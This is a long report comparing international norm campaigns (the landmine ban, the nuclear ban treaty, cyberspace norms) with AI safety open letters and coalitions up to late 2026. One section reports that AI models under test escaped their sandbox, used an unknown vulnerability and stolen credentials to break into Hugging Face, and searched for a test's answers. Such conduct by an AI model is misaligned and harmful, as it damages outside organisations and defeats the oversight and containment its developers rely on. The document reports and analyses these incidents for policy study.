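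Delegates adopted the Ottawa Treaty on 18 September 1997. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts that 122 countries signed it in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December, and that Canada both signed and ratified on the first day. It came into force on 1 March 1999. Members may never use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields.

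The campaigners could not have done this alone. Canada provided a place to meet and set the deadline, and its diplomats recruited other governments. This is middle-power support on the five-step scale of sponsorship.

The campaigners did take over the monitoring. In June 1998 they created Landmine Monitor, a network of researchers that reports every year on what each government has done. The researchers have no right to inspect anything and work mostly from public information. Treaty members also report on themselves, but the treaty has no other regular monitor of this kind. A drawback is that the campaign is judging the success of its own treaty, though it publishes its evidence and asks governments for corrections.

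The United States has funded some of the Monitor's research, though not its work on the ban itself, and in 2024 was among the three largest donors to mine clearance. A great power can thus support much of a treaty's purpose while rejecting its central rule, but it can also stop funding that work. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that the American freeze on foreign aid disrupted mine programmes around the world.

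### What non-members did

Bower's argument is strongest on trade. At least nine non-members, including the United States, Russia and China, have at some time formally halted exports of antipersonnel mines. Landmine Monitor, which published its first report in 1999, confirmed no transfers between states until November 2024, when the United States announced that it would give mines to Ukraine. The treaty cannot be the only reason for those 25 years without a confirmed transfer, because the American export ban dates from October 1992, the same month the international campaign began.

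Production also fell. More than fifty countries once made these mines, and as many as forty have stopped, including the non-members Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States. In 2025 the International Campaign to Ban Landmines listed twelve producers, all non-members. Only four (India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea) appeared to be actively producing or developing mines. The others stayed on the list because they had not promised to stop for good.

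The figures on stockpiles are less reliable. The campaign estimated that non-members held about 160 million mines in 1999 and perhaps fewer than 50 million in 2025. But an earlier estimate put China's stockpile alone at 110 million, and in 2014 China told the campaign that it had fewer than five million. That difference alone could account for most of the apparent fall, and it is unclear how China counted its mines.

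Countries outside the mine ban treaty have restrained their use of mines least. Myanmar's army has laid them every year since 1999, and Russia has used at least 13 types in Ukraine since February 2022. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020. About half were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty, according to figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Many of the Syrian victims were returning home to land where fighting had ended, so casualties are a poor measure of current mine use.

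American landmine policy has changed with the president. Landmine Monitor took the United States off its list of producers in 2014, put it back in 2020 after the first Trump administration rolled back limits, and removed it again after President Biden restored them in June 2022. Biden's policy also ruled out exports, but he sent mines to Ukraine two years later. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) reports that the second Trump administration reversed American limits again in 2025, and that US forces may have scattered antivehicle mines from the air in Iran in March 2026. The treaty does not cover antivehicle mines, but Gator, the system that may have been used, also carries antipersonnel mines.

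Bower had good reason in 2015 to think that the treaty had changed American behaviour, but it turned out that each new president can undo that change.

Diplomatic support for the ban kept growing while practice got worse. Every year the UN General Assembly votes on a resolution in favour of the ban. In 1997, 142 states voted for it and 18 abstained. In 2024, 173 voted for it, 14 abstained, and only Russia voted against. More than a dozen countries joined the treaty after first voting for the resolution, so the vote may have encouraged them to join. But voting for the resolution requires nothing of a state, and the growing support did not predict what happened next.

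### Five withdrawals

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025 that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Finland followed on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Each withdrawal took effect six months after notice. No country had left the treaty before. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

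All five gave the threat from Russia as their reason. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states said their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in their weapons. TRT World's *Poland, Baltics signal intent to withdraw from landmines treaty* quotes the speaker of the Lithuanian parliament, who said that the enemy "is not bound by any conventions". Finland's prime minister said, more cautiously, that Finland faced no immediate military threat but wanted to prepare for a changed situation.

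Their own armed forces had recently advised otherwise. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's forces said there were "far more efficient and modern weapon systems than landmines". In December 2024 his Estonian counterpart told a parliamentary committee that Estonia did not need to leave. The Finnish Defence Forces had said in 2022 that they did not consider the mines a critical capability. The commanders may have changed their minds as the war in Ukraine went on, or the politicians may have wanted to show resolve to Russia and to their voters. Finland did not publish the review behind its decision, so outsiders cannot check its reasons.

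The governments that left still behaved as if the norm existed. They gave reasons, promised to respect humanitarian law, and gave the required six months' notice. They had also condemned Russia's use of mines. In October 2024, nine months before it gave notice, Finland had joined the other Nordic countries in reaffirming its commitment to the treaty.

Opponents used most of the means available to campaigners. The UN secretary-general, the Red Cross, at least 22 member states and 101 Nobel laureates objected or expressed concern, and more than 80,000 Europeans signed a petition, but no government changed its decision. The campaign itself called other members' public reaction to the year's setbacks "relatively muted".

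The treaty still has 162 members, and Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026) reports that Lebanon joined in 2026 during a conflict. But most members have no hostile army on their border, so they give up little by keeping the ban. Eight members had a land border with Russia at the start of 2025. Five have left and a sixth, Ukraine, claims to have suspended the treaty. Only Norway and Belarus remain, and Belarus is Russia's ally. Norway's border with Russia is short and remote, which probably makes the ban easier to keep.

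Ukraine's case shows how a norm can weaken in stages. In April 2025 Ukraine still denied in its official report that anyone in the country produced antipersonnel mines, although Ukrainian groups were describing their production on social media. By denying a breach, the government conceded that the ban bound it. In July it instead disputed how far the ban extended, claiming a right to suspend the treaty until the war ends. It argued that Russia's invasion was a "fundamental change of circumstances", which can sometimes release a state from a treaty. The campaign replied that this rule does not apply during armed conflict and that the ban has no wartime exceptions.

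The older pattern has held between Thailand and Cambodia. After mines injured Thai soldiers on the border in July 2025, Thailand accused Cambodia of laying them and used the treaty's procedure to demand an explanation through the UN. Cambodia said the mines were old. A British mine expert who examined pictures of them thought they had been in the ground for a few months at most. Cambodia may well have broken the rule, but neither government has said that laying the mines would have been acceptable.

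The withdrawals could also do lasting damage to the norms against trading and producing mines, where the treaty had been most successful. The National reports that Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers and that Polish officials have raised the possibility of exporting them to allies. Finland plans to begin making a million in 2028.

### The nuclear ban

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) began in 2007 and followed the model of the landmine campaign, but it targeted a weapon that great powers value far more. In 2013 and 2014, Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on what a nuclear explosion would do to people, which moved the discussion away from military strategy. Supporters then took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto.

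On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty that forbids its members to develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The Netherlands, the only NATO member at the negotiations, voted against it. ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize that year, as the landmine campaign had twenty years earlier. The treaty came into force in January 2021, and more than seventy states had joined by the end of 2025.

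None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the nuclear ban treaty, nor has any NATO member. The number of members therefore matters less than it did for the landmine ban. In 2025, before Finland and Poland left, the landmine ban's members included 36 former producers, and members had destroyed more than 55 million mines. No member of the nuclear treaty had nuclear weapons to destroy, and nearly all had already promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 never to acquire them.

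Supporters reply that the treaty works through stigma. They do not expect Washington or Moscow to sign soon, but they hope to make nuclear weapons shameful enough that investors and allied governments will not want to be associated with them. ABP, a large Dutch pension fund, decided in January 2018 to sell its investments in companies that make nuclear weapons. Supporters also see the nuclear powers' hostility as evidence that the treaty matters. The United States, Britain and France announced on the day of adoption that they would never join, and in 2020 the Trump administration urged members to withdraw. In June 2022, after Russia had made nuclear threats over Ukraine, the treaty's members condemned all nuclear threats. Five months later the leaders of the G20, which includes the United States, China and Russia, declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons inadmissible.

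Sceptics answer that the nuclear-armed states are not disarming. All nine are modernising their arsenals, and by common estimates China has more than doubled its number of warheads since 2017. Restraint in using nuclear weapons goes back to 1945, so the treaty did not create it. The G20 statement also has a simpler explanation, which is that China's president had spoken against nuclear threats earlier that month and Russia could not easily ignore him. Some sceptics add that stigma works only where people can criticise their government freely, so it would put more pressure on Washington than on Moscow or Pyongyang.

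So far, the sceptics have the better case on whether the nuclear ban treaty has changed how nuclear-armed states behave. American opposition suggests that Washington worried the treaty would weaken its allies' support for nuclear deterrence. That influence on allies is real, but it is a smaller effect, and the treaty has since lost some of it. Germany and Norway sent observers to the treaty's first two meetings, in 2022 and 2023, but not to the third in 2025.

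### Private proposals for cyberspace

Campaigners worked with governments to write a treaty in both the landmine and nuclear cases, whereas in cybersecurity a company and a private commission themselves wrote norms for governments.

Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, proposed a Digital Geneva Convention in February 2017. Governments would promise not to attack technology companies or critical infrastructure, and to report software flaws to the makers instead of hoarding them. An independent body would investigate attacks and say publicly which state was responsible. Three months later, the WannaCry attack disabled computers in British hospitals by exploiting a flaw that the US National Security Agency had kept secret. The flaw was in a Microsoft product, so the company also had a commercial interest in the proposal.

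No government took up the convention. In April 2018 Microsoft and 33 other companies signed a more modest Cybersecurity Tech Accord and promised not to help governments attack innocent civilians and businesses. In November 2018 President Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a set of nine non-binding principles that Microsoft strongly supported. More than fifty states signed at the start, along with hundreds of companies and other organisations.

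The Paris Call of 2018 included some of Microsoft's aims, such as protecting infrastructure and limiting the spread of malicious software. It encouraged the responsible disclosure of flaws but did not require governments to give up the ones they had collected, and it created no body to identify attackers. The United States joined in 2021, but China and Russia did not. The Paris Call gained a great power's support, which Microsoft's proposed convention never did, by leaving out the promises that would have restricted intelligence agencies most.

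The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace had more success in influencing official wording. Two research institutes set it up in 2017 with support from the Dutch government, and its members included former ministers and technical experts from many countries. Its best-known proposal was that nobody should intentionally and substantially damage the "public core" of the internet, the systems that everyone's traffic depends on, such as routing, domain names and undersea cables. The idea came from a 2015 study for a Dutch government advisory council.

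The Paris Call adopted this norm in almost the same words. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 gives the EU's cybersecurity agency the job of helping to protect the public core. In 2021 two UN groups, whose members included the United States, Russia and China, agreed to reports that mentioned infrastructure essential to the "general availability or integrity" of the internet. The reports did not use the phrase "public core", but they clearly drew on the commission's work.

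There is little sign that either effort changed what states do. In 2022 Russia disabled thousands of satellite modems across Europe as it invaded Ukraine. American agencies reported in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had hidden in US power, water and transport networks, apparently to prepare for a conflict. No state is publicly known to have tried to bring down the global domain name system, but every great power relies on it, so they would probably have left it alone anyway.

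Breaches of a norm against intentional damage are also hard to prove, because a state can always say that the damage was an accident. When ships damaged cables in the Baltic Sea in 2023 and 2024, investigators struggled to establish whether the crews had meant to.

### How the cases compare, and what carries over to AI

| | Landmine ban | Nuclear ban | Digital Geneva Convention and Paris Call (2018) | Public core of the internet |
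|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the banned act | High | High | Low | Medium, because it depends on intent |
| Visibility of breach | High, except near the front line | High for possession | Low | Medium; people notice the damage but not who did it |
| Value of the act to great powers | Low to medium | Very high | High | Low |
| Middle-power support | Strong: Canada, Austria, Norway | Strong: Austria, Mexico and others | Strong for the Call (France), none for the convention | Medium: the Netherlands, France |
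| Established? | Yes | Among members | Weakly | Partly |
| Spread beyond its authors? | Yes, including some practice of non-members | Yes, but to no nuclear-armed state | The Call did, including to the United States | Yes, into EU law and UN reports |
| Kept when costly? | By few of Russia's neighbours | Little test, since members gave up no weapons | No clear case | No clear test |

The campaigns' methods seem to have mattered less than how much the great powers valued what they were asked to give up, though four cases cannot prove much. The landmine and nuclear campaigns used similar arguments and coalitions, and both produced a clear ban. States that did not join changed their behaviour much more over landmines, which many of their own generals could do without.

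For AI, the result will therefore depend on what a norm requires. A few weeks of outside testing takes some of a developer's time and money, so accepting it is closer to giving up landmines than nuclear weapons. A promise not to build the most capable models would be closer to giving up nuclear weapons, because both companies and governments expect great advantages from those models.

AI campaigners could also follow the landmine campaign in choosing strong rules over full membership. They could ask three willing developers to sign a demanding text, as Canada did with willing states, and use it to put pressure on the others. The 2018 Paris Call shows the alternative, in which more signatories promise less.

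The landmine campaign's monitoring will be harder to copy for AI. Mines leave victims and fragments, and factory markings on some mines in Ukraine show that Russia made them as recently as 2021. A skipped safety test leaves no physical evidence, so researchers who wanted to run an equivalent of Landmine Monitor would need information from company staff or from evaluators with access to the models.

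The comparison between landmines and frontier AI is weakest on the number of producers. Dozens of countries made landmines and many more could use them, so each country that joined the ban spared some people from injury even while Russia and China stayed out. There are so few frontier AI developers that a single refusal matters far more. In this respect they are more like the nine nuclear-armed states than the landmine producers.

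Frontier AI developers are easier to watch because there are few of them. They are also subject to governments in a way that states are not. The EU can impose legal requirements on an American company, whereas nobody could compel the United States to join the landmine ban.

Campaigners could also borrow the landmine treaty's rules on leaving. A member must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the notice expires, it must stay until the war ends. A similar notice period for a developer's public promises would at least give employees, customers and regulators time to object, although objections did not stop the five European states from leaving the treaty after they gave notice.

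## Coalitions of scientists, campaigners and company employees

The landmine campaign began with six organisations that wanted the same ban. Campaigners for AI safety have relied more on open letters, which can gather thousands of signatures within weeks but commit nobody to further work. Scientists, campaigners and company employees published at least eight large appeals between March 2023 and October 2026. The early ones mostly warned about what AI might do, and the last few came after AI systems had broken into real companies.

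### How organisers build a coalition

A coalition's organisers start by choosing a demand. In September 2025 two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning things that AI must never do or be used for. The organisers give examples, such as a ban on systems that copy themselves without human permission, but they endorse no particular red line and leave the choice to scientists and diplomats.

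They then recruit a few people whose names will bring in others. *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (Jackson, 2025) lists Bengio among the first signatories, along with Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI and later won a Nobel Prize. Granovetter's threshold model suggests why such names matter, since some scientists will sign only after seeing that respected peers have. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, had a similar aim when it published a one-sentence statement on extinction risk in May 2023. It wanted to create "common knowledge" that many experts take the most severe risks seriously, so that people who shared the worry would find it easier to say so.

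After publishing the first names, organisers try to recruit more signatories. The Red Lines call grew from about 200 prominent signatories to more than 300, along with over 90 organisations from countries including Nepal, Nigeria and Brazil. Several of the organisations are Chinese, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the developer Z.ai. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories of President Macron's declaration, the Paris Call, in November 2026, so two nonprofits had recruited a company that his declaration had not. But the nonprofits asked much less of Z.ai, because the Red Lines call contains no commitments for companies to keep.

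The last step is to get the demand onto an official agenda, and the Red Lines organisers had an unusually detailed plan for this. They launched during the UN General Assembly. They hoped that willing countries would raise red lines in the G7 and G20, that an AI summit in India in February 2026 would endorse the first few, and that a UN dialogue in Geneva in July would produce a fuller list. Under the plan, either the General Assembly or a group of ministers would open the way to treaty negotiations by December.

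The organisers held six workshops in five countries in the first six months and dealt with diplomats from more than twenty countries. They report that the same six areas of risk came up independently at every workshop, including cyberattacks, loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because one campaign convened all the workshops, and people who agree that AI cyberattacks are dangerous may still disagree about which models are too dangerous to release.

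Governments had not agreed on red lines by late November 2026. On 24 September, three months before the campaign's deadline, the organisers were still asking them to open negotiations, according to CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). On 24 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Even if governments keep to his timetable, they will miss the campaign's deadline by almost a year. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* had warned at the launch that the signatories would find it hard to turn their words into action.

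### Eight appeals compared

| Appeal | Date | Demand | Signatories | Addressed to | What followed by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | March 2023 | Pause training of the most advanced models for at least six months | More than 30,000 | AI laboratories | No laboratory paused in response |
| Extinction-risk statement | May 2023 | Treat extinction risk from AI as a global priority | Leading scientists and company heads | Nobody in particular | Britain's prime minister quoted it before the first AI safety summit |
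| Global Call for AI Red Lines | September 2025 | An international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | About 200, later more than 300 | Governments | No agreement |
| Superintelligence statement | October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | More than 1,500 at first, later over 50,000 | Nobody in particular | No prohibition |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | March 2026 | 34 principles, from labelling to criminal liability | More than 40 organisations and many individuals | Mainly the American public and lawmakers | No law known to rest on it |
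| Pacing the Frontier | July 2026 | Develop the tools to slow automated AI research if necessary | 1,134 company employees, later more than 1,300 | The US government | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it; Washington rejected calls to slow down |
| Civil society moratorium call | September 2026 | A global moratorium on frontier AI | More than 60 organisations and experts | No single government | No moratorium |
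| Scientists' letter on containment | October 2026 | An international body for containment standards and incident reports | About 400 scientists from 34 countries | Governments and developers | No such body |

The number of signatures on an open letter is a poor guide to its effect. The pause letter, organised by the American nonprofit Future of Life Institute, drew more than 30,000 signatures, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. Elon Musk signed it and then founded his own AI company. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concludes that the letter had no effect on the pace of the industry. The statement that a prime minister later quoted had far fewer signatories, but they included the heads of the companies whose products it warned about.

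### Breadth and precision

A vague demand attracts more signatories than a precise one, but it is harder for a government to carry out. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both signed the extinction-risk statement, which proposes no action. According to Jackson, neither they nor Musk signed the Red Lines call, which, unlike the earlier appeals, asks for binding rules.

Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. It concerns automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. It asks the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier". Signatories did not have to believe that anyone should use that technology or those institutions yet.

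The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, attributes much of the letter's success to its wording. The drafters asked for preparation instead of a slowdown, and wrote "pacing" where earlier campaigners had written "pause". They also left out the full scale of the danger many signatories fear. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to be catastrophic, objected to this vagueness. He thought most readers would take "address emerging risks" to mean recent break-ins, while some signatories meant the end of human control over the world. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but defended it, arguing that a letter containing the word "stop" would have lost many signatures.

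Mowshowitz is probably right about the signatures, but the vagueness also lets the US government fund a single research project on verification and claim to have done what the employees asked, because the letter does not specify any tools.

The September statement by the Red Lines organisers is much more specific than the Red Lines call. The organisers ask governments to limit recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself, until it can happen safely, and to set a common threshold that independent experts verify. They also ask for an authority that can enforce rules and for auditors who choose their own tests. Four days after publication, 22 organisations and nine individuals had backed the statement, fewer than had backed the Red Lines call. One would expect a more specific statement to attract less support, but this one was too new for a fair comparison.

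The Pro-Human AI Declaration achieved breadth in another way, by offering each member something it wanted. According to TAG24, its 34 principles include compulsory labels on AI-generated content, a ban on legal personhood for AI, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. The conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several faith groups endorsed it. Most of the supporting organisations listed in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) are American, so the coalition is broad politically but not geographically. Having so many principles also gives opponents more to object to, and members may split if a legislator offers them only three of the 34.

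Signatories can interpret even a seemingly precise demand differently. The superintelligence statement calls for a prohibition on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and "strong public buy-in". BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* counted more than 1,500 signatories in the first days, and the AI Safety Newsletter later put the total at 50,000. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, read the statement much more mildly than the word "prohibition" suggests, saying that it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

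The landmine campaign largely escaped this trade-off, because a total ban was both precise and easy to explain, and soldiers could recognise a mine when they found one. AI campaigners do not yet have a comparable demand, because people cannot tell by looking at a model whether it is superintelligent or whether AI research is moving too fast.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that an autonomous attacker had broken into its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #78*.

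Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI's first account of the incident. OpenAI was testing two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system, in a sandbox meant to isolate them from other computers. The models got out of the sandbox and found a previously unknown vulnerability that gave them access to the internet. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to enter Hugging Face's production systems, where they looked for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and reported it to the police before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into outside organisations during tests.

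Campaigners responded at once. The Future of Life Institute called the Hugging Face attack *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026) in a newsletter with more than 60,000 subscribers. On 3 September, the legislators who sponsored three American state laws on frontier AI used the same phrase in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). They warned that models researchers cannot control put essential systems at risk.

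*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, but the letter was probably already in preparation. It is about automated research, which Anthropic had written about in June, and it doesn't mention Hugging Face. More than a thousand people at rival companies are also unlikely to have agreed on a text within a week. The break-in probably gave the letter's demand a much larger audience.

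The containment letter of 13 October responds more directly to the break-ins. Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) says that around 400 scientists asked for an international body to set containment standards and to keep, and eventually publish, a register of serious incidents. Developers would first run new models on computers with no connection to outside networks. The break-ins brought publicity and also made the scientists' request more precise, because they could name a particular failure and the practice that would have prevented it.

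In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic and others instead called for a worldwide effort to strengthen cyber defences. They published OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which predicts that AI-enabled attacks will soon spread. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted that week that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the Hugging Face attack. Governments could support the companies' proposal without restricting any developer, which makes it attractive to officials who want to respond without regulating.

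### Company employees

Employees can put pressure on a developer by refusing to work, which outside campaigners cannot do. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. This norm lasted until February 2025, when Google withdrew the promise. By then, defence work had become more attractive to AI companies.

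The most effective staff letter in the AI industry sought to reinstate a chief executive, not to set a safety norm. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. He returned within days. The employees had shown their power, but they used it against a board whose job was to put the company's mission ahead of its profits.

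Employees can also describe what outsiders cannot see. In June 2024 thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns except to the companies that might be at fault. The thirteen, six of whom stayed anonymous according to The Hill, asked companies to stop forbidding criticism on matters of risk. In early 2026 more than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their employers to keep the limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that Anthropic had refused to drop from a Pentagon contract.

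*Pacing the Frontier* had many more senior supporters than these earlier letters. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei and two other Anthropic founders, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed too. Support was uneven across companies. Mowshowitz reproduces a count from the evening of 28 July that divides the signatories by each company's staff on LinkedIn:

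| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The staff totals used to calculate these shares are rough and include people who don't work on research. Even so, a strike by such small shares of the staff would not stop a company unless the strikers were unusually hard to replace, as some of the signatories are. But the letter contains no threat to stop work, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, so signatories there were agreeing with their employers.

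A reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that staff letters work when they pressure management, as in 2023, and that this one would fail because it tries to change American policy. The reader compared the signatories to the physicists who built nuclear weapons, opposed their use and had little influence. Another reader, who said he sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that public statements by credible people make it politically safer for officials to act. Both arguments are plausible. American officials have little reason to fear a walkout at Anthropic, but they may find it easier to discuss slowing down after AI researchers have raised the subject.

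The letter may have affected relations between the companies more than policy in Washington. Business Standard quotes Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, as writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". This resembles a stag hunt, a situation in which each developer would hold back if it trusted its rivals to do the same. By signing together, senior staff at competing companies gave one another some evidence of what their rivals might accept. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to go further and start designing the mechanisms before the government became involved.

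Employees may not keep their influence for long. Mowshowitz expects it to decline for a reason found in the letter: if AI systems take over most AI research, companies will have less to lose when researchers leave.

### Scientists across the US-China divide

American and Chinese scientists have agreed on limits for AI that their governments have not. The main forum is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of small meetings where senior researchers write a short joint statement. The first meeting was near Oxford in October 2023, followed by Beijing in March 2024 and Venice that September. FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, as a signatory of all three statements, and Hinton of the last two.

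Participants at the Beijing meeting agreed on five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek undue power, substantially help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers about whether it might do any of these things. Fortune (2024) reports that after the Venice meeting, three winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and about a dozen other scientists urged governments to work together on safeguards.

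Scientists have some advantages over diplomats in this work. They share a technical vocabulary and can discuss what a model might do without first settling who would inspect it. They also have no authority to commit their governments, so a concession on wording doesn't bind either country. Physicists from both sides of the Cold War held similar talks at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957. They discussed how to verify a nuclear test ban while their governments were still negotiating one.

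The Chinese participants are less independent of their government than Hinton is of his. Most work at state universities or institutes and would probably not sign a text that Beijing strongly opposed. This limits what a joint statement can contain, but it also means that their signatures suggest Chinese officials can at least tolerate the wording.

The Red Lines organisers cite the scientists' Beijing statement as a precedent and use its rule on self-replication as one of their examples. Yao signed their call, as did Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, and Yi Zeng of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

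The scientists' influence on the two governments is harder to find. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but this was not one of the five Beijing red lines. The agreement also required little of either country, because neither was planning to let AI make such decisions. A limit on autonomous cyberattacks, which was on the scientists' list, would be a harder test, and the behavior of OpenAI's models in July 2026 showed why such a limit might be useful.

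### Cheap signatures and conflicting demands

Critics say that signing an open letter requires no sacrifice, and what some signers did afterwards partly supports them. Musk signed a call for a pause and then began competing to build frontier models. Executives who warned in 2023 that AI could cause extinction kept building larger models. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, called it "intellectually dishonest" of Amodei to warn about the technology in public while developing it.

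The charge is less fair to junior employees. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the letter's public list from launch day, has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. Almost a quarter withheld their names, even though the chief executive of Anthropic had signed and OpenAI supported the letter. They presumably thought that signing openly could harm them.

A signature that is easy to give is poor evidence that the signatory will keep a norm when doing so requires sacrifice, but it can show others that they would not be alone in proposing one. The Center for AI Safety wanted its statement to have this effect.

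The coalitions also ask for incompatible things. More than 60 organisations and experts called for a moratorium on frontier AI in September 2026, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. The employees' letter, by contrast, asks only for the ability to slow down later. The Elders, a group of former leaders, prioritised military use, human rights and data centres' use of electricity and water. Two of the Elders also signed the Red Lines call.

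Companies have sent mixed messages too. In July, the same month as *Pacing the Frontier*, several AI companies signed a letter praising open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The software developer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic did not sign it and that the company published its own position three days later. The two letters do not strictly contradict each other, but a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. The more capable open-weight models become, the harder it will therefore be to control the pace of anything built on them.

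A government that faces several incompatible requests can choose the one that is easiest to meet. Campaigners have only partly dealt with this problem. The Red Lines organisers ranked their priorities in September and said that the list was not exhaustive, which helps their own members but doesn't resolve the campaign's disagreement with groups that want a moratorium.

### Were the break-ins just bad engineering?

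LeCun did not sign the scientists' letter of October 2026. He argues that the summer's incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not signs of an existential risk. The letter partly supports this view by describing some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" that better sandboxes could have prevented, as quoted in Lowyat.NET's *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*.

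LeCun's explanation doesn't defeat the letter's demand, because bad engineering is a common reason for safety standards. If a leading developer could not contain its own models during a test, others may do worse. The weak sandbox also explains only part of what happened at Hugging Face, where the models found a previously unknown vulnerability and used it without instructions to attack anyone. LeCun's objection is stronger against campaigners who treat the break-ins as evidence that AI will soon permanently escape human control. Hugging Face stopped the attack itself, and looking for the answers to a test is very different from trying to take over the world.

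LeCun, the letter's signatories and OpenAI all treat a model's escape from its test environment as a failure that somebody should have prevented. OpenAI published an explanation and admitted that it had reacted too slowly. Finnemore and Sikkink identify a norm by whether actors feel obliged to justify themselves, and by that test a norm of containment already exists. The dispute is about who should enforce it. The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems, and four days later the scientists asked for a new international body.

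### Opponents organise too

Leicht (2024) argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that safety campaigners had moved too early. They asked for rules on dangers that did not yet exist, so companies would have borne immediate costs while the public saw no benefit. Some campaigners also made AI-assisted biological weapons sound more imminent than later evidence supported, and lost credibility with officials. Their broadest alliances were easy to attack. When SAG-AFTRA backed a California safety bill in 2024, critics could say that actors simply wanted to protect their jobs.

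Leicht also observed that many of the bill's critics kept opposing it after its author made substantial concessions, and predicted that they would organise faster next time because they now knew one another. They soon had far more money. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. By comparison, the Future of Life Institute's advertising campaign in five American states, which accompanied the Pro-Human AI Declaration, cost $8 million. But the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports AI safety rules.

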